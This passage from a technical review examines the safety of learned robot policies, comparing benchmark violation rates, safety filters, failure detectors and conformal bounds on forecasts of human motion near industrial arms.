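WoG moved in 98.92 percent of the dangerous test cases before training and in 9.67 percent afterwards. That later rate ranged from 0.5 percent when the scene showed a threatened hand to 18 percent for objects that might fall. Ten of the thirteen untrained policies tested moved in every dangerous case.

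These figures measure whether the policy stays still more than whether it judges danger well. A policy counts as unsafe if any part of its proposed movement exceeds a small threshold, even if the movement would take the knife away from the hand. The dangerous images had also all been edited by a model, while the ordinary ones were real photographs, so WoG may partly have learned to recognize edited images. Testing it on staged photographs of real hazards would help show whether it responds to the hazard or to the editing. The policy also received only a single starting image and never controlled a robot in these cases.

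Refusal training made WoG worse at harmless work. Its success rate fell from 73.7 to 64.1 percent on one set of standard simulated tasks and from 46.9 to 43.8 percent on another. Standing still can also be unsafe, for example when the robot is already holding a hot pan over someone's arm. Yin and colleagues plan to collect movements that resolve a hazard instead of only avoiding action.

### How often capable policies break safety rules

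Most released policies had no such training. Fan and colleagues measured how these policies behave by adding safety rules to two existing simulated tests, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks. They left the tasks unchanged and checked each recorded run against up to eight kinds of rule. A run fails if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot shifts an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, or it tilts an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. Rules apply only where they make sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle that belongs in a wine rack.

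Fifteen of the eighteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs but broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of them. In the kitchen, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful runs. The table shows some of the 27 results.

| Policy | Tasks | Success | Runs with no rule broken | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Tabletop | 69% | 77% | 16% |
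| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94% | 72% | 25% |
| π0.5 | Tabletop | 97% | 78% | 22% |
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 98% | 82% | 17% |
| π0 | Kitchen | 32% | 44% | 38% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Kitchen | 47% | 41% | 56% |
| GigaWorld-Policy | Kitchen | 43% | 52% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 82% | 50% | 46% |

Xiaomi's policy succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy but was no safer. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because nothing in current training or testing penalizes an unsafe path to the goal.

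Some of the violations may come from the tasks or the rules. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. The thresholds are also proxies. A run can pass with a steady force of 190 newtons, although ISO/TS 15066 allows only 140 on a hand. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed the ranking of the policies fairly little, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute violation rates. In a small trial with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

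Excessive forces typically lasted only one control step on the tabletop and four in the kitchen, with little build-up beforehand. A program that monitored only the contact force would therefore provide almost no warning.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about capability. It builds hazards such as heated cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps into 66 simulated scenarios, and classifies each run by whether it succeeded and whether it was safe.

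| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

In this study, the most capable policy was also the safest, and the weaker ones failed more dangerously. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on good perception and control, and that filters added afterwards can't replace these. The two studies are compatible if skill mainly prevents clumsy accidents. A policy that misjudges a gap will both fail at the task and hit things, and better training fixes both problems. But once a policy can do the task, more skill doesn't by itself stop it from nudging a neighbouring glass.

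The ForesightSafety-VLA results also bear on the claim that a policy can account for a hot cup. Heat and energy hazards were the hardest of the five groups for both policies with separate results. OpenVLA-OFT completed 35 percent of those runs safely, and ACT completed 12 percent. In one run, a robot lifted a pot but spent about 40 percent of the time closer to a heat source than the warning margin allowed. The language model behind a policy may associate stoves with burns, but this didn't reliably keep the arm away from a stove.

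### Tests with a person in the scene

None of these results involve a person. The scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people, and the "collaborative" hazards in ForesightSafety-VLA concern two robot arms getting too close to each other. RoboShackles shows hands and bodies, but it gives the policy only a still image of them.

LIBERO-Safety comes closest to the situation at a packing bench. It has 75 tasks in five groups. In one group the robot works with a simulated person, and in another it must steer around a simulated hand holding something in mid-air. Cui and colleagues trained the policies on the collision-free demonstrations and counted a run as a success only if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule. The figures below are percentages.

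| Policy | Person, basic task | Person, position varied | Person, reworded instruction | Hand, still | Hand, moving | Hand, new object and pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| π0.5 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 |

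π0.5 did best overall, but it completed only about half of the runs with an unfamiliar object in the hand. Many of its failures were harmless. The trained policies often stopped, wavered until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. Still, π0.5 collided with something in 10 percent of those runs. The planner that had produced the demonstrations, which knew every object's exact position, never collided and succeeded in 87 percent.

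Increasing the number of training demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 lowered π0.5's collision rate only a little, from 12.7 to 10 percent of runs. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but if each further tenfold increase cut the rate by the same proportion, it would take almost ten of them to reach 1 percent. In a separate test, rearranging the objects on a table raised the collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent.

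Only five of the 75 tasks belong to the level with moving hands, and the scene description sets the path of each moving object in advance. The simulated hands don't flinch, reach for a falling bracket or get used to the robot, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't capture unpredictable human behaviour. The benchmarks therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether policies knock over glasses, but very little about whether they avoid a worker who steps in from the side. Trials of learned policies beside real people have been small.

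### What Google DeepMind puts around its policies

Google DeepMind combines training with other safeguards. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a stack of them stops most accidents. The safeguards cover the meaning of a request, the robot's physical movement and the way people operate it. In the July 2026 model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a layered system in which a reasoning model judges whether a task is safe. Beneath the policy, conventional controllers should plan collision-free motion and manage balance and force, and the robot's hardware should have its own safety functions.

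Much of the safety work the company describes concerns the reasoning model. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2* presents a training method that teaches models to reason step by step about a particular robot's limits, which developers supply as written instructions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer test that checks whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to the policy, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

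The November 2026 release added a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. According to 凤凰网, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Argon is a general model, and its score doesn't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the arms in the Mercedes-Benz trial. Refusing harmful requests also doesn't protect a worker whose hand is in the way while the robot carries out a harmless one.

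Google DeepMind's terms are more cautious than its announcements. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its reasoning model, tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. On a plain reading, the model may help protect a worker at a packing bench, but the worker's safety must not depend on it.

### A tendency without a bound

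The main objection to safety training is that it gives the policy a tendency to behave safely but sets no upper limit on how often or how badly it can fail. After preference training, π0.5 broke a rule in 9.2 percent of runs. If a run took 20 seconds, that would be about 17 violations an hour. This is millions of times the failure rate that PL d allows, though the comparison is loose because most of the violations would be knocked objects, not injuries.

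Training also can't remove the blind spot inside an action chunk, however well the policy has learned to avoid hands. Later changes to the policy may also weaken what it has learned. Parada says developers can adapt the On-Device 2 model to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. If nobody stands near the robot in those examples, the developers would have to retest whether the adapted policy keeps away from people.

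Supporters reply that training doesn't need to provide the bound, because an outer layer such as a separation monitor can. A policy that keeps clear of people by itself will trigger the monitor less often, so the robot stops less and gets more done. It will also make fewer unsafe movements if the monitor fails. Suppose a hidden fault disables the monitor at some point in an eight-hour shift, and a check at the end of the shift finds it. On average, the robot will have run unprotected for four hours. In that time, a policy that needs the monitor once a minute will have made about 240 unsafe movements, while one that needs it once in 100 hours will have made one in only about 4 percent of such cases.

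This is a good argument for doing both, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. The four benchmarks test policies without a monitor, so they don't show how much less often a monitor would have to step in. The layers also have to fail independently. If the policy and the reasoning model each miss one person in a hundred, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both use the same camera and glare hides a worker, both will probably miss that worker, a problem that a separate scanner avoids.

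The reply also applies only to hazards that the outer layer can measure. A scanner will stop the arm before it reaches a child, but it doesn't detect that the cup in the gripper is hot or that the pan's handle is sticking out. The trained policy, perhaps with a reasoning model above it, may be the only protection against those hazards.

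## Treat the robot's uncertainty about its own actions as a hazard

A robot can burn someone by spilling soup from a pot, even if its arm stays well clear of them. To help prevent this, developers can supplement the trained policy with a separate program that predicts how each movement will affect the pot. But some of its predictions will be wrong, and it gives no protection when it mistakes a harmful movement for a safe one. Supporters of treating uncertainty as a hazard therefore want the program to step in when it predicts harm or has no good basis for a prediction.

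*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives household examples of failures that are easy to recognize in a picture, but whose causes are very hard to express as a formula for the robot's movements. Pouring coffee too fast makes it overflow, and pulling a mug too quickly out of a cupboard can bring other dishes down. Many such failures become unavoidable before they are visible. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none has left the bag yet.

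### The point of no return

Nakamura and colleagues built a latent safety filter to detect that moment in advance. Its world model has two parts: an encoder that compresses the camera images into a latent state z, which in their simplest test is a list of 544 numbers, and a transition model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state shows a failure.

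The last part is a value function V, which looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a, and E averages its predictions if there are several. The value of a state, V, is the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from there. Suppose a robot has begun to lift a bag, and ℓ is 0.6. If lifting further leads to a state with a value of −0.3 and lowering the bag leads to one with a value of 0.2, then V is 0.2, the smaller of ℓ and the safer action's value. If every action led to a negative value, V would also be negative and a spill would be unavoidable, even though the classifier still gave the current state a positive score.

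V can't be computed exactly for states with hundreds of numbers, so reinforcement learning approximates it. Training takes place inside the world model, so it doesn't require thousands of real spills. When the robot is working, the filter runs each proposed action through the world model. If the predicted state has a value above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value.

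In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would have been useless. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent.

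For a test on a real arm, the team recorded 1,300 interactions with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost only one sweet. A better policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter doesn't obstruct good movements.

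The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated the M&M's bags as equivalent to the Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how the softer bags move. This filter cannot signal when its predictions no longer apply.

### A car that jumps to safety

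In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) illustrate the problem with a simulated car that drives at a constant one metre per second and can only steer. The car must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but none of the training recordings show a car entering the rectangle.

When the researchers give the world model a series of steering actions that leads into the rectangle, it predicts the car's path into the rectangle but then wrongly places the car in a safe spot elsewhere. World models often produce familiar-looking outputs for unfamiliar inputs, in this case an image of a car in the open. The classifier detects no failure in that image, so the value function learns that driving into the rectangle is safe. The fallback policy may then even steer towards the rectangle, since it picks the action with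 the highest predicted safety.

Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is a poor remedy because predicted states usually do look familiar. Seo and colleagues tested such a check in a version of the car task where the recordings contained no failures. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states it classified correctly) was 0.77, compared with 0.94 for their own method, which judges the step from one state to the next.

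### Counting ignorance as failure

That method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of small networks to the world model, ten for the car and five for a robot arm. Each network learns from the same recordings to predict the next latent state and how widely it may vary. The networks start from different random weights, and training makes their predictions similar where there is plenty of data, but they may still differ where there is none.

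UNISafe measures their disagreement as

u = H( (1/K) Σₖ fₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(fₖ)

where fₖ is the prediction of network k, K is the number of networks, and H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose that a certain push moves a block anywhere between 1 and 3 centimetres, and the recordings contain many such pushes. All five networks then predict the same spread, their average is no wider than each of them, and u is close to zero. For an unfamiliar push, one network may predict 1 centimetre and another 8. The average is then much wider than any single prediction, and u is large. The measure thus separates ignorance, which more data would reduce, from chance, which it would not.

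The next step is to decide how much disagreement is too much. For a task with the arm, Seo and colleagues set aside 100 recorded runs. They take the level of disagreement that 95 percent of the steps in each run stay below, sort the 100 levels, and use the 96th as the threshold ε, following the rule of conformal prediction. They then replace the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier finds a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The recursion for V stays the same, so the filter now also avoids states from which the robot can't help ending up somewhere the networks disagree. An ordinary alarm would react only once the robot was already there.

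The simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, chance and ignorance combined | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
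| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. A version that did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The results also depend on the task policy. With a policy trained by imitation, UNISafe cut failures from 44 to 15 percent but left 28 percent of runs unfinished.

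The largest gain came on a real arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the earlier filter. Since every replay would have toppled the tower without a filter, this test doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt good play.

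Accounting for uncertainty helps less as training data accumulate. In another car test, the training set held 1,000 careful drives and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With 50 random drives, UNISafe kept the car safe for 82 percent of the hardest starting positions, compared with 63 percent for the earlier filter. With 500 or more random drives, the two filters classified states equally well.

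### What the threshold guarantees

The conformal step bounds how often UNISafe wrongly flags a familiar situation. With the block-stacking settings, a new run like the recorded ones has at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in no more than 5 percent of its steps. There is no corresponding bound on how often UNISafe misses a new danger, because calculating one would require a representative sample of the dangers that the data left out.

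Even a useless detector can pass this calibration. If all five networks were copies of one another, their disagreement would always be zero and so would the threshold. The detector would satisfy the guarantee because no familiar step would exceed the threshold, but it would also miss every dangerous step. Only tests with real hazards can distinguish such a detector from a good one, and they cover only the hazards that someone thought to test.

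Seo and colleagues say that their assurance covers only one component and that a prediction may be wrong even when UNISafe classifies the situation as familiar. The reinforcement learning that approximates V adds its own errors, which the calibration doesn't measure.

### When the predictors agree and are wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe in that situation. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement between the networks barely changed when the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. The images and steering actions were similar to those in training, so the networks all predicted the old speed.

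Cao and Bansal's filter compares the world model's last prediction with the next camera image, whereas the ensemble compares predictions only with one another. The filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the new image, and draws a ball around the next prediction with a radius set by the recent errors. It then uses the lowest value of V in the ball. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once, the ball grew, and the filter steered away in time.

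The radius adjusts itself through the permitted miss rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error fell outside the ball and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes later balls larger, and each hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits offset one miss, so over a long run about a fifth of the errors fall outside the ball.

A fixed upper limit on the radius loosens this bound. With the settings used on the real arm, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75 percent of runs, the error exceeds the radius in at most 45 percent of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This guarantee is too weak to protect anyone by itself. The method also responds only to observed errors, so it gives no protection if the first wrong prediction causes the harm.

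Cao and Bansal's filter still did well in practice. In 480 runs, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin while one of four filters monitored it. In the runs where the filters received images about two-thirds of a second old, Cao and Bansal's rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other three, which included UNISafe. In a simulated task with an arm and a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback policy.

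A robot's action can also cause harm by chance, even when its world model predicts the probabilities correctly. For example, a fried egg may flip as a robot slides it from a spatula onto a plate, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras can't detect. UNISafe deliberately excludes this kind of uncertainty from its measure of epistemic uncertainty, and its value function averages over the possible outcomes. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) instead uses a second network to search for the worst plausible outcome, with conformal prediction determining which outcomes count as plausible. The robot then chooses the action that does best against that worst case.

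In one test, a car's steering sometimes reversed at random. The failure rate was 11.4 percent when planning for the average outcome, 6.1 percent when planning for the worst of ten random samples, and 3.8 percent when searching for the worst plausible outcome. On a real robot arm, the search method cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

None of these remedies can restore information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If a cup of hot tea and a cup of cold water produce the same latent state, the filter must treat both as hot or both as cold. Developers can add safety labels when they train the world model, or train a separate encoder on those labels alone, but neither method will help if the cameras recorded no difference between the cups.

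### Alarms for policies without a world model

A simpler kind of program monitors the policy and raises an alarm when a run seems likely to fail, without having to predict what will happen to the pot or the blocks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which is trained only on successful runs. Its best score comes from a network that turns the image features of successful runs into standard random noise. Features from an unfamiliar scene come out as values too large to be typical noise. FAIL-Detect raises an alarm when this score rises above a band calculated from other successful runs.

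A policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, so Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two scores in a detector called FIPER. One measures how unfamiliar the recent images are. The other measures how scattered the policy's action chunks are when many are sampled from the same images. FIPER measures this scatter with entropy instead of variance because a policy that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two tight clusters of movements, which have high variance but low entropy. A policy that is uncertain what to do produces widely scattered movements, which have high entropy.

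Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and tried several rules for when to raise an alarm. A constant threshold stays the same throughout a run, a band follows the typical rise and fall of the scores, and a pointwise threshold is set separately for each moment. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the longest permitted run.

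| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores above a constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores above a band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores above a pointwise threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score above a constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The rule that catches 91 percent of failures also flags more than a third of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's score on the same tasks. FIPER has a conformal bound on false alarms, but the bound doesn't cover pointwise thresholds, because every moment of a run gives another chance of a false alarm. As with UNISafe, no version of the guarantee limits missed failures.

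If a robot usually succeeds, most alarms would be false. The robots in the Mercedes-Benz trial sorted brackets correctly 96 percent of the time, which means 40 failures in 1,000 attempts. If FIPER's rates carried over, it would catch about 36 of those failures but also flag about 336 successes, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. This estimate is rough because Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the conditions to make their policies fail.

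"Failure" here means that the robot did not complete its task in time. A misplaced block therefore counts as a failure, but hitting a worker's elbow while stacking every block does not. The alarm time is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how much time remains before something goes wrong.

FIPER's tests covered policies trained for a single task. *SAFE* (2025) extended failure detection to VLA policies that perform many tasks. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), SAFE trains a small probe on the policy's internal features to predict at each step whether the run will fail. The probe needs recordings of both failures and successes, and it may become unreliable when conditions change. SAFECAST addresses this by changing the data used to train and calibrate the probe. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when in a run the failure begins, which matters more for safety than classifying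 the whole run as a success or failure.

### What to do after an alarm

Slowing down is the mildest response, and it is often enough. When a person steering the Skittles robot swung the bag from side to side, Nakamura and colleagues' filter slowed the movement and nothing spilled. Slowing also gives the cameras more time and lowers the energy of any contact. But it can't undo a mistake. If the robot has already yanked the bag up too fast, the sweets will fall even if it then slows down.

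A robot can stop without predicting what to do next, and industrial robots already have reliable hardware for stopping. This is usually the best response when an arm is holding a bracket, but it may be the worst when the arm is holding a tilted pot of soup over someone's lap, because the soup keeps pouring.

A fallback policy could set the pot upright. But it relies on the same world model, which the alarm indicates may be unreliable, and Seo and colleagues warn that a learned filter may act at random or make matters worse in unfamiliar conditions. Their full rule for UNISafe therefore checks the fallback action too. If the networks also disagree about its result, the robot halts and should ask a person for help. Trying the fallback before halting seems right, provided that a separate monitor checks the fallback movements for people in the way. The original policy must also be able to resume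 afterwards. Cao and Bansal found that some runs never finished because that policy had not learned to continue from where the fallback left off.

By asking a person, the robot can learn things it doesn't know, such as whether the pot is hot. An answer takes seconds at best, so the robot first has to reach a position in which it can wait. Asking also takes up the person's attention. If each attempt took 20 seconds, FIPER's most accurate rule would produce about 60 false alarms an hour on a robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time. At that rate, the person will soon stop looking closely. Frequent alarms are better used to slow the robot, with calls for help reserved for the cases that remain uncertain.

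### With a person in the scene

These tests, which used bags, blocks, towers and tomatoes, had no bystander to protect. In one of FAIL-Detect's experiments, a person pulls at a towel that the robot is folding, but only to disturb the task. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) comes closer to a safety test with people, using a latent filter to steer a Unitree G1 humanoid around obstacles that each have a one-metre safety boundary. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, mentions a filter that uses learned models of force for robots that help people dress. According to the review, such filters are useful in practice but lack strict guarantees.

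A moving person would make the next state harder to predict, because it would no longer depend mainly on the robot's action. If workers at a bench reach left half the time and right half the time, the models in a well-trained ensemble will all predict that same split. Because their predictions differ so little, UNISafe would raise no alarm, even though it couldn't predict which way a worker would reach. Seo and Bajcsy's search for the worst plausible outcome fits this case better. It would resemble the worst-case rule of separation monitoring, but with a learned limit on what the person might do instead of a fixed top speed.

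Training data would also be a problem. Nakamura and colleagues' filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, which is why they recorded 150 spills. Developers cannot record burns in the same way, so they would need substitutes, such as the edited images that Yin and colleagues used for refusal training.

The Skittles filter also ran only 15 times a second, so even if it predicted spills perfectly, it would need a faster separation monitor running alongside it.

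## How often forecasts of human motion fail

A robot that relies on a forecast can hit someone who moves outside the predicted region. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, but a system that makes 25 forecasts a second makes 90,000 an hour. If one forecast in 10,000 were wrong, the system would make nine wrong forecasts an hour. Supporters of forecasting therefore have to show that almost all wrong forecasts are harmless.

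Thumm and colleagues presented their camera-based forecaster in April 2026. They have since revised the work and added an estimate of the forecaster's dangerous failures per hour, which is just below the PL d limit.

### From a forecast to a region around the body

The system carries its estimate of each joint's error from the two camera images through to the forecast. Around each forecast joint position, it then draws a sphere with the radius

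r = α·√λ_max(C)

Here C is the covariance matrix that the network predicts for the joint, and √λ_max(C) is the standard deviation in the direction where the forecast is least certain. The value of α comes from conformal prediction. The team divides each error in held-out recordings by its predicted standard deviation and sets α so that 99.99 percent of the results are no larger than α. If α is 9 and the network gives a wrist a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the sphere has a radius of 27 centimetres. Each joint has its own α for each of the ten future moments in a forecast.

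The spheres apply only to moments 40 milliseconds apart. Between those moments, the system lets each sphere grow at 2 metres per second, up to 8 centimetres. It then joins the spheres at the two ends of a body part into a capsule and adds the body part's thickness, taken from a German table of body measurements. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues describe the software for this step in *SaRA*. It can compute a person's reachable set in a few microseconds.

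SARA shield normally checks the robot's path against capsules that grow at a person's top speed from the last measured pose. Here it uses the forecast capsules instead. The rest of its proof stays the same, so the only new way it can fail is if a joint leaves its sphere.

### Turning misses into failures per hour

Thumm and colleagues define two events. F is a prediction failure, in which at least one joint lies outside its sphere at one of the ten moments. D is a dangerous failure, in which the robot touches the person after the shield has approved the movement. If every joint stays inside its sphere, an approved movement can't lead to contact, so D can happen only when F does. This gives

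PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N is the number of checks per hour. The shield checks the robot's motion every 4 milliseconds, so N is 3,600/0.004, or 900,000.

The team measured P(F) on recordings from Human3.6M. The calculation uses 1.3 percent, the upper end of a confidence interval, so the observed share was lower. At 1.3 percent, some joint would be outside its sphere in 11,700 checks an hour. To keep PFH_D below one in a million, fewer than about one in 12 billion of these misses may lead to contact. The system's safety therefore depends much more on P(D | F) than on forecast accuracy.

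No experiment with people could measure a rate that low, so the team estimated it by simulation. A program took each failed forecast and the person's true movement, placed the person at a random position and angle around a robot, and started the robot at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place task. In 265 billion placements, the robot touched the person four times.

Four contacts could be a lucky result. At the confidence level the team chose, 99.999 percent for the whole calculation, the expected number could be as high as about 21.5. The upper limit for P(D | F) is then 21.5 divided by 265 billion, or 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and

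PFH_D ≤ 900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

This estimate is 5 percent below the PL d limit. Much of its size comes from statistical caution, because using the four observed contacts directly would give about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The formula also counts a collision several times if it spans several checks, which raises the estimate further.

### How the forecast compares with the worst case

The team ran the same calculation for the standard worst-case model, with a top speed of 2 metres per second, and for two variants of the forecast. One variant uses a single large α for all joints and moments. The other skips conformal prediction and assumes errors follow a normal distribution with the predicted covariance.

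| Method | Joint positions missed | Forecasts with a miss (upper limit) | Median volume of a region | Simulated contacts | PFH_D (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.0005% | 0.29% | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, single α | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Forecast, separate α | 0.016% | 1.3% | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast, not calibrated | 0.68% | 18% | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 0.016 |

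The main version's regions have a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case model's 0.686. If the regions were spheres, their radii would be about 28 and 55 centimetres, so the robot could typically come about 27 centimetres closer, which is a large gain at a packing bench.

Without calibration, the system could fail dangerously about once in 62 hours. A normal distribution puts 99.99 percent of errors within about 4.6 standard deviations, but the calibrated spheres are roughly twice that wide. People's movements produce many more extreme errors than the network's covariance implies, so a forecaster's estimate of its uncertainty isn't safe to use without correction.

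The version with a single α has a lower failure limit than the worst-case model, and its typical region is smaller. However, its region is sometimes very large. One region in twenty exceeds 6.35 cubic metres, compared with 3.24 for the worst-case model. An engineer could use the worst-case region in those cases. The combined failure limit would then be at most the sum of the two methods' limits, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is much further below the PL d limit than the main version's failure limit.

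### What the estimate rests on

The simulated person was always within 10 metres of the robot but stood in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. A worker at a packing bench might be in the robot's path for most of the shift. If contacts increase in proportion to time in the path, the estimate passes the PL d limit at about 2.4 minutes an hour. At 30 minutes an hour, it reaches 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to PL a, the lowest grade. Even taking the four contacts at face value, the estimate at 30 minutes would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, or PL c.

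The worst-case model's limit would also rise, to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. But that model produced no contacts, so its limit reflects only the number of placements, and a longer simulation might lower it. Thumm and colleagues say the placements should mirror the real workplace, so anyone who installs such a system would have to repeat the calculation for that workplace.

The small number of people recorded is a more serious limitation. The team trained the network on five people's movements, set the values of α using half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested only on a seventh person. The 99.999 percent confidence therefore reflects only how well the team sampled that person's movements and does not account for how much other people differ.

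Changing the person raised the miss rate to more than one and a half times the intended rate, even though everyone had performed the same list of activities in the same studio. The spheres should have missed 0.01 percent of joint positions but missed 0.016 percent. In the April version, which aimed for 1 percent, they missed 1.75 percent.

The 265 billion placements replay the same 436 failed forecasts about 600 million times each, changing where the person stands without adding new ways of moving. If one worker in a hundred lunges in a way that this test subject never did, more placements won't reveal it. The 436 failures also aren't independent, because consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses and often fail together. The team reduces its sample size to allow for this when it estimates P(F), but the replay still draws on only these failures.

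Before the test, the team also removed all movements faster than 2 metres per second. The worst-case model assumes there are none, so removing them tests both methods under the same assumption. But it also leaves out the movements that are probably hardest to forecast. Fast movements were not especially rare in these recordings. In the April version, which assumed a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case regions missed about 2 percent of joint positions, and the team noted that people had exceeded the assumed speed.

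The estimate applies to recordings from two studio cameras, but a trial with a real Franka arm used one depth camera, whose errors the calculation doesn't include. In that trial, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. The system also has only a single channel of sensing and computing, so one fault, such as a frozen image, could disable it even if its forecasts are good.

### When the input looks unfamiliar

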